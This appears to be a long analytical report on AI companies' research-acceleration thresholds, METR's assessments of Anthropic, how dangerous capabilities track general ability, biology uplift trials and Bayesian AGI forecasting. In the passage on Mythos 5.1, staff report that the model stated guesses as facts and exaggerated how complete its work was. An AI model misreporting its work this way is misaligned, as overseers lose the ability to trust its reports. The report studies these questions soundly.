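Forecasters have rarely cited ASL-3 or Critical as a reason to expect AGI sooner, but Cotra (2026) based a timeline on an AI research threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion. She thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

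OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also treats faster AI research as a turning point. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that he wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. An essay by Pachocki appeared alongside an OpenAI post on "recursive self-improvement", the usual term for AI that builds better AI. Willison (2026) wrote on his blog, "I think it's their new AGI".

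This view is a little too strong, because a finding in another domain can slow AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the company restricted work on Astra because of its hacking ability, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. However, work on other models took up about 85% of the difference, so the total hardly changed.

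### How the companies define the thresholds

Anthropic added an AI research threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and replaced both parts in February 2026. The current wording dates from July 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have two levels for AI research.

| Company | Threshold | What would cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 to February 2026 | AI R&D-4 | A model that can fully automate entry-level AI research work |
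| Anthropic, March 2025 to February 2026 | AI R&D-5 | A model that can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing power and of efficiency in using it |
| Anthropic, since July 2026 | Automated R&D | Models that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubled rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation |
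| OpenAI | High | A model whose impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework | Acceleration | A model whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
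| Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework | Automation | A model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost |

Meeting either half of Anthropic's current threshold is enough to cross it. In the first half, "competitive cost" means within a factor of five. For the second, Anthropic must observe or expect twice the usual rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares the new rate with the one it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest rate it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. It must also think the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

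Some of these thresholds are much closer to AGI than others. A company could reach OpenAI's High level by giving all its researchers an excellent assistant, while people still chose every project and checked every result. A superhuman research scientist would be much closer to AGI, though even that system might be poor at jobs unlike research. OpenAI's Critical level also requires a fivefold speed-up, while Anthropic's threshold requires a twofold one, so a company could cross Anthropic's threshold and still be far from Critical.

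The consequences differ too. A model rated High for self-improvement needs only stronger security, because the risk doesn't come from the people who use it. OpenAI has promised to halt development if a model is rated Critical. If it kept that promise, its progress towards AGI would stop, at least for a time, after the announcement that looked most like a sign that AGI was imminent. Anthropic makes a narrower promise, to delay development of a model that crosses its threshold if it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

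### Doubled progress and doubled productivity

Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example. If computing power and the efficiency of AI methods each grow threefold in a normal year, AI development becomes 3 × 3 = 9 times more powerful. Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one, which would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times more powerful.

Anthropic adds that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose, in the same example, that AI makes every researcher twice as productive and the methods therefore improve twice as fast. The efficiency of the methods then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in a year. But computing power still grows only threefold, because writing code faster does not make chip factories build more chips. Combined growth is 3 × 9 = 27 times, which is a year and a half of normal progress.

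To reach 81 times without extra computing power, the methods would have to become 27 times more efficient in a year. That much improvement normally takes three years, so research on methods would have to go three times as fast, not twice.

Even a doubling of progress on methods is optimistic. Researchers who can write experiments twice as quickly may still have to wait for computers to run them, and the easiest improvements may already have been made. OpenAI similarly reports that as AI takes over the easiest tasks to automate, the remaining tasks take up more of its researchers' time and become the new bottlenecks.

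OpenAI's Critical level would require far more. If a company made five normal years of progress in one, the total in Anthropic's example would be 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000.

### Anthropic's findings up to September 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new leading model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. So although Anthropic announced no crossing, it did much of the work that one would have required, namely a written case about models pursuing their own goals. Someone watching only for a change of level would have missed this.

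The method was subjective partly because Anthropic relied on asking its staff how they used the models. METR (2026) reviewed the relevant part of Anthropic's February risk report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. This second criticism matters more to forecasters because progress could speed up before AI replaced any researchers.

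The problem became more pressing with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic measures general progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months.

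The estimated speedup depended on which model was taken as the start of the faster trend. The index rose 1.86 times as fast as before if the trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The first figure is just below the required doubling and the second is more than twice the requirement, though both come from the same few models.

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card, the company accepted that the gains were above the earlier trend but attributed them to advances by human researchers. Its technical staff reported being about four times as productive with the model as with no AI, but Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Both figures could be right, for the reasons in the example above, though METR suspected that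 the staff's estimate was too high.

In July, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5, which it did not consider close to replacing its researchers. By then, recent models had beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so it no longer gave those tasks much weight. It did not run them at all for Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic instead used several other kinds of evidence for Mythos 5.1, released in September. Employees who had worked with the model daily before its release found that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, failed to check important claims and ignored key instructions. These are serious faults in a researcher, though Anthropic considered them milder than those of some earlier models.

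The company had also built a test called CoBench from real problems its engineers had solved. CoBench gives a model the code, logs and internal messages from a past date and scores how well the model finds the cause of a fault. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below Opus 5, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

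On the capabilities index, Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, compared with 160.73 for Opus 5 and 159.46 for Mythos 5. Anthropic took this to mean that Mythos Preview had raised the trend line once without making it steeper, and that progress had since continued at its normal pace. But the margin of error for Mythos 5.1 ran from 158.2 to 169, a range equal to about eight months of progress at the pace before Mythos Preview. A score this imprecise can't reveal a modest change of pace over one or two releases.

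### OpenAI's findings and the "research intern"

Astra, which reached Critical in cybersecurity, remained below even High in self-improvement. OpenAI based this finding on five tests:

| Test | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Research debugging | Finds the causes of 41 real faults in OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to solve |
| KernelGen 1P | Writes fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware |
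| NanoGPT | Speeds up the training of a small language model on one chip |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improves an existing small model in five hours, choosing its own data and methods |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Competes on 72 machine learning problems |

Astra scored 78% on the debugging test, a meaningful improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol but still below the score that OpenAI regards as a sign of High ability. Astra also beat Sol on NanoGPT, but OpenAI cautioned that success with a small training run does not show that a model can design and operate a run at the scale of OpenAI's leading models. A computer can do most of the scoring on all five tests, and none of them covers choosing which problem to study. Failing them is therefore stronger evidence that a model is not an automated researcher than passing them would be that it is one.

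Three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Unlike a safety tier, the research intern is a target that OpenAI hoped to reach, and the company judged for itself whether it had. The announcement is good evidence of what OpenAI is trying to build, but it is less believable than a Critical designation would be, because reaching the target did not oblige the company to add safeguards.

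OpenAI published a lot of data with the announcement. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by use more than $7,000. The number of experiments per person was the highest since records began in January 2025, though OpenAI also had much more computing power than before.

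These figures measure activity better than they measure progress. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 days measure how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents can replace. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

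The intern milestone and the finding that Astra is below High can both be true, because an intern who needs regular correction is less useful than a very good mid-career engineer. But OpenAI has not published a way to convert agent-days, success rates or test scores into the "impact" that defines High, so outsiders can't tell how close the company is to High.

### METR's tests of open-ended research

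OpenAI's tests mostly leave out open-ended research, but METR tested Mythos 5.1 on it before release. Anthropic published the findings in its system card. METR had access to the model for ten working days and also drew on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

Mythos 5.1 did particularly well on a restricted version of a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, scoring much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for tasks like this. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level on Sunlight, which tests open-ended research and report writing, and on a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. These two tests required the most judgement, and the Anthropic researcher had noticed the same weakness in judgement.

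METR suspected that doing well on clearly scored tasks would not be enough to automate AI research fully or speed it up drastically. Much of this research gives less frequent and more expensive feedback than a test does, so researchers rely more on foresight and on finding their own ways to check progress. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks, but would still noticeably speed up researchers.

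A few tests over two weeks are limited evidence, but together with the staff's experience they make it unlikely that Mythos 5.1 could replace a company's whole research staff, the first half of Anthropic's threshold. They are weaker evidence about the second half, because research could go twice as fast if people chose the ideas and agents did most of the engineering, even though the agents would fall short of experts when working alone.

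### The disagreement in November 2026

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. A private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private measures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

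METR then published the most detailed outside study of the question so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

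METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's capabilities index was rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

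METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra's extrapolation depends on there being no such bottleneck, but failing to find one does not show that progress will keep accelerating.

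Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold now depended partly on how one read the rule. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. The policy requires a doubling that is plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation, and 80% would seem to satisfy the attribution requirement. But in the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic said it had not seen a "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration". This could mean that AI must account for the whole doubling, a stricter test.

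METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it, though she had not seen the unredacted report. She also quoted Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That statement is a warning and not a finding, because it comes from Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, and companies have legal reasons to mention every serious risk there.

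The dispute continued when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 a few days later. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) titled his discussion of how the company treated automated research "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR as finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, but left out that the finding was restricted to well-specified tasks. The restriction matters because Mythos 5.1 was weakest on open-ended work in METR's tests, so a doubled pace on benchmarks could bring AGI forward by less than the doubling suggests.

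### A threshold that keeps moving

Anthropic has acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning that it is hard to measure. Anthropic has changed the definition four times since introducing it in October 2024, sometimes substantially. For example, AI R&D-4 concerned entry-level work, while the current threshold concerns the whole research staff or the pace of the entire field.

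The last two revisions both ruled out readings under which a company would cross the threshold sooner. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant double the progress in AI capabilities, not double the productivity of researchers. In July, it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other causes slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. Anthropic said the April change better reflected its intent and the July change dealt with issues that had come up in discussion. But it made both changes as its models were approaching the threshold, and critics could reasonably have preferred a fixed definition.

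The July change makes the threshold more useful to forecasters. Forecasts based on past trends already allow for AI that only keeps progress on its existing course. The threshold now covers the case where those forecasts would be wrong because progress has outpaced the trend. The definition will also matter to anyone who wants to restrict self-improving AI by law.

Outsiders have little chance of checking the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This precaution is sensible if AI research is accelerating, but it means companies have the most reason to hide the best evidence about the threshold. Even people who saw all the evidence were unsure, because much of the removed material had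 several plausible interpretations.

An announcement may also come too late to serve as a warning. OpenAI calls the fivefold speed-up in its Critical threshold a "lagging indicator", and a company can't confirm that the speed-up has lasted several months until those months have passed. Anthropic admitted in September that it would have trouble measuring very recent acceleration. METR did not publish its doubts about the models of 15 July until 5 November, nearly four months later. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace during that time, it made more than seven months of normal progress before the public learned that it might have crossed the threshold.

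## Do dangerous capabilities rise together with general ability?

Outsiders seldom get a clear finding about AI research, so most of the announcements they see concern weapons or hacking. Forecasters can use these to judge general progress only if dangerous skills improve along with a model's other abilities. Over several generations of models, they mostly have. The link is much weaker between one model and its immediate successor, and a company can weaken it further by training a model heavily in one subject or removing its knowledge of another.

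### Hazardous knowledge and general ability in 2024

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated which AI safety tests measure safety and which mostly measure how capable a model is. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, and rescaled them so that every test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across the models, and took each model's weighted sum as its general capability score.

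This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results, which was possible only because models that did well on one test usually did well on the rest. Researchers call this shared variation a common factor, much as psychologists do when people who are good at one kind of mental test tend to be good at others.

Ren and colleagues next compared the capability score with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. They used rank correlation, which measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the models, from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical orders). The correlation was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. The paper reports these figures as negative because it treats more hazardous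 knowledge as less safe. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.815.

Resistance to jailbreaks didn't rise with general ability. More capable models were slightly worse at it on the three sets of attacks that Ren and colleagues tried. The method therefore doesn't automatically produce high figures like those for hazardous knowledge.

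The measured link between dangerous capabilities and general ability partly reflects what the tests cover. Understanding dangerous biology requires a lot of ordinary biology, so test writers include many questions on the basics. *FUSE* (2026), a more recent set of tests for chemical and biological dangers, contains 3,773 knowledge questions, of which 3,469 cover prerequisite science. Some models scored up to 16.8 percentage points lower on a narrower subset of 138 questions than on the full set. A test that consists mostly of general science will track general ability closely, even if its hazardous questions do not.

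### One factor, and what it leaves out

Newer studies have found a similar pattern in ordinary benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79).

That agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic adapted to track its own progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method. Few models have scores on all the same tests, so the researchers use models with scores on several to work out how hard each test is. They then place every model and test on one scale. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a capability measure based on a different set of benchmarks,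 and the two measures had a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, a single component captured 79.4% of the variation. The four benchmarks that stand in for paid professional work, including OpenAI's GDPval, did not form a separate factor. A simple average of the other tests accounted for 77% of the variation in a professional-work test that Zhu had held back. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and these results suggest that a general score is some guide to performance on such work, or at least on tests of it.

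Splitting the general score into three factors raised the 77% to 81%, so a single score misses a little useful information. Earlier researchers disagreed on the number of factors. One team found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this conflict partly to tests that cover too few kinds of ability.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main component captured only about half the variation in benchmark scores. The next component separated models that are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's, hence "Claudiness". This fits the company's focus on coding agents.

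Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one factor dominates. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on all sorts of tasks, so a developer who improves it gets better results on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want models that can do everything and developers pay to improve each ability. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds, but Epoch AI thinks Claudiness is modest evidence for the contingent one.

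The distinction matters for interpreting safety tiers. In a deep world, a model that becomes dangerous at biology has almost certainly become better at law and accounting too, whereas in a contingent world the developer may only have spent more on biology that year.

A strong common factor also doesn't mean the models are close to AGI. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. Schoolchildren's test scores correlate well, and so would the scores of a group of models that were mediocre at everything.

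### Comparing a model with the one before it

All these correlations come from collections of models that differ greatly in age and size. The smallest model in Ren and colleagues' collection had half a billion weights, and the largest was among the best freely available models of early 2024. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart in time will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark, which raises correlations.

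Suppose that a model's score on a weapons test equals its general ability plus a random amount with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 point. Among models from many years, general ability might have a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation between general ability and the weapons score is then 2 ÷ √(2² + 1²), or about 0.89. Among models released within a few months of one another, the standard deviation of general ability might be only half a point. The correlation then falls to 0.5 ÷ √(0.5² + 1²), or about 0.45, even though each extra point of general ability still adds one point to the weapons score.

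Zhu's data point in this direction but don't settle the matter. Release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. After Zhu removed the effect of date, that factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the true change could be anything from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise.

After a tier announcement, people usually want to know how much better the new model is than the last one. In that narrower comparison, dangerous capabilities and general ability can be only loosely linked. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, hacking ability rose by a large amount, with almost no change on a broad index of benchmarks or on one of the biology tests.

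### From written tests to the laboratory

The correlations above involve test scores, but the biology thresholds concern what a person can do with a model's help. In a June 2025 review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg examined the biological tests of eight AI developers. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

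Ho and Berg thought many of these questions were far from practical work. WMDP often resembled a science quiz. One part of LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, asks models to find errors that the test writers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. They had more respect for the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical troubleshooting. Expert virologists averaged only 22.1% on its questions in their own specialities. Even on this test, they thought a low score was reassuring but a high one was ambiguous.

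Companies' other tests were difficult to judge because the companies published so little about them. For example, the upper reference point in Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 was five times the internet-only score. That would have been 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100%. Ho and Berg also found that existing tests hardly covered manual laboratory skill or access to equipment, the obstacles that sceptics consider most important. They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3 because the tests could not rule out that possibility.

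Two studies published in February 2026 show how much the kind of task matters. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written questions and computer-based problems. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices work in a real laboratory. Participants in both studies could use leading mid-2025 models, including Claude Opus 4.

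| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Setting | Questions and coding tasks on a computer | A physical laboratory |
| Time allowed | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Main result | 4.16 times more accurate with models | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
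| 95% range for the uplift | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.74 to 2.62, for a typical task |

On the computer-based tasks, novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. In the laboratory, participants had to complete three core tasks that together simulated part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without.

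The models may still have helped people in the laboratory. People who had them got further through 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of those without them. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty range includes no effect. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

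Specialists and people with strong forecasting records had expected more. In a companion survey, they predicted that 27% of the group with models would finish, compared with 12% of the group without. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together once they had seen the result and one another's estimates. Before that, they had still disagreed widely after months of impressive model scores on written tests.

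### Why high scores gave so little help

A test measures how a model answers an expert's precise questions. A novice may not know what to ask, may leave out an essential detail, and may not notice a wrong answer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show someone how to handle a sample. Zhang and colleagues saw a related problem even without a laboratory, where models alone often scored higher than novices using them.

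*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis from November 2026, casts doubt on the idea that manual skill was the main barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, people first had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which requires no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of 60 people as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use the right pieces with the right method. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the manual part was up to 41%, far higher than it had seemed.

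Many of the failures began with bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better, so a new trial might find greater uplift. Such improvements would probably come from general progress in analysing data and understanding users. If so, practical uplift would follow general ability, but with a delay nobody has measured.

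Current models still seem to lack some of the judgement that laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a different test from LAB-Bench, gave models the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had made a decision, and asked what to do next. Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. A one-sentence hint often showed that a model had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. The researchers' company, Gamow Labs, designed the test, and each model took it only once, so the exact scores matter less than the kind of failure. METR noticed a similar weakness in judgement when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on open-ended AI research.

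OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* gives a reason older tests might have missed the problem. Many of those tests use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, while everyday lab work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

Scores on written biology tests track general ability much better than they track practical danger. A precautionary designation that relies on these tests may therefore be better evidence of broad scientific knowledge than of the danger it is meant to address. But broad scientific knowledge is only one part of AGI, and models already had a great deal of it by 2025.

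### Why hacking is a better indicator than biology

Hacking has much more in common with ordinary work on a computer. Finding a security flaw involves reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does and testing ideas about how it might fail, much like fixing a bug. In a contest held by DARPA, a US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The same system could do both because most of the work of fixing a flaw is finding it.

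Testers can also check directly whether an attack gives access to a system, and the result doesn't depend on a novice's skill in carrying out the model's instructions. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on a simulated attack against a weakly defended company network. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished six or seven times in ten.

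Testing biological capabilities to a similar standard is far slower. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A biology designation will therefore usually rest on substitutes for such a trial, while a cybersecurity designation can rest on the model's actual performance, as Astra's did in September 2026.

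But because hacking is easy to check, it is also easy for companies to train. A computer can set a model thousands of practice attacks and reward the successful ones without a human grader. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that hacking agents will increasingly learn this way, as coding agents already have, and rely less on procedures written by experts. Nobody can automatically grade a business strategy or a difficult conversation with a patient this way. Hacking could therefore advance well ahead of such work, which may partly explain why Astra improved so much more at attacking software than on the general index.

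A confirmed cybersecurity designation is therefore good evidence of progress in software work, which is a large and valuable part of cognitive work, but weak evidence of progress in jobs where success is hard to define.

Biology may become more like cybersecurity in this respect. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that general-purpose agents can increasingly operate specialised biological design software by themselves. As more biological work moves onto computers, skill with software will matter more, and a model's biology results should follow its general ability more closely.

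### Specialised training, missing knowledge and worn-out tests

Past correlations reflect how companies have trained models so far, and most of those models were general-purpose. Some newer models are specialised. OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, outperformed its general model GPT-5.5 on life-science tests, according to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026). Other developers have begun to build cybersecurity models, and *Hephaestus* (2026) gives the example of one based on Llama 3.1, an older general-purpose model from Meta. A specialised model could cross a threshold in its own field without any advance in general ability.

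Training a model for one specialty can also leave its dangerous capabilities in other areas unchanged. Meta's Code World Model, trained mainly for programming, scored no higher on chemistry and biology than other open models of similar ability, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). The comparison is a weak test because one of those models was also built for coding, but it showed no sign that extra training in code had made Meta's model more dangerous in biology.

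Developers can also weaken the link by removing dangerous knowledge from a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an "unlearning" method that lowered a model's WMDP score while largely preserving its general abilities. The lower score doesn't prove the knowledge is permanently gone, since someone might recover it with more training. Developers could also leave hazardous texts out of the training data from the start. If companies did this widely and it worked, they could release much more capable models without ever reaching a biology threshold, so a lack of threshold announcements wouldn't indicate slow progress.

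These methods are harder to apply to hacking. A company can leave detailed knowledge of dangerous biological viruses out of a model for office work, but it can't remove the ability to understand code from a model it sells to programmers. This is another reason to expect hacking ability to stay more closely tied to the abilities companies sell.

Finally, scores on a test stop rising with general ability when the test becomes too easy. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that scores can rise because a model saw similar questions in training. Once every new model scores near the top, the remaining differences are mostly chance, and the test can't distinguish a slightly better model from a vastly better one.

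## How far a "cannot rule out" finding should move a forecast

When a company announces that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, the model may not have that ability, and the ability may have little to do with when AGI arrives. A forecaster can account for both doubts with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability after new evidence. With plausible inputs, a precautionary designation in biology raises a forecaster's estimated chance of AGI from 30% to about 33%. The increase is smaller if the company had warned that the designation was coming.

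### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 30% chance is the same as odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. To take account of a piece of news, a forecaster multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the news if the event is coming ÷ probability of the news if it is not)

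If the finding was equally likely whether or not the forecast event is coming, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the forecast doesn't change. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 0.5 give a probability of 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%.

For comparison, when the Strait of Hormuz closed during the 2026 Iran war, the forecast chance of a US recession that year rose from about 25% to about 35%, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything*. The odds rose from 0.33 to 0.54, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 for a sudden oil shock, a well-known cause of recessions.

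### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by some date. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would do so by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these figures gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so a 30% chance would fit a date in the mid-2040s. People who expect AGI sooner would assign the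 30% to an earlier year.

Next, suppose that if AGI is coming by the chosen date, there is a 0.8 probability that today's best model can already give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. If AGI is not coming by then, the probability is 0.6. A company whose model has crossed the threshold announces a designation 98% of the time. Because it is cautious, it also announces one 40% of the time when the model has not crossed. The probability of a designation is then:

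- if AGI is coming by the date: 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.864
- if it is not: 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.748

The likelihood ratio is 0.864 ÷ 0.748, or about 1.16. The odds rise from 0.43 to 0.50, and the forecast from 30% to 33%.

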